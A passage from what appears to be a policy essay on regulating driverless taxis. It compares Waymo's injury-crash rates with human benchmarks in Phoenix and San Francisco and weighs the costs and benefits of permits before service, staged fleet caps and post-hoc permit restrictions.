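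A single total can also mislead because human crash rates differ by city. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with a rate of 1.5 would be 23 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 78 percent below it in San Francisco. A useful rule would require companies to report miles by city and road type, with empty miles counted separately. If companies object that the figures would show competitors where they do business, the state could publish them a few months late.

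### Permits before service

The best argument against permits is that delay can lead to more injuries. Human drivers in Phoenix have about 1.4 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo. If a slow approval kept 10 million driverless miles off the road and people drove all of them instead, there would be about 14 more injury crashes. But if the taxis would have driven half of those miles without passengers, people would drive only 5 million miles instead, and there would be about four more injury crashes.

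This calculation assumes a company as safe as Waymo. A permit is more useful when a company has no safety record, because the state can limit it to a small fleet at first and let the fleet grow as evidence accumulates. Nevada could do this if its caps were lower.

A test before service would miss some faults. Waymo introduced its school bus fault in a software update years after it began carrying passengers. California's permits didn't stop Waymos from entering closed freeway lanes, but the state could restrict Waymo's permit afterward. If Arizona had that power, ADOT could act on a software fault without having to call it mechanical. Companies would have less certainty, and officials might overreact to one alarming video, but a quick hearing and a deadline for ADOT's decision would limit that risk.
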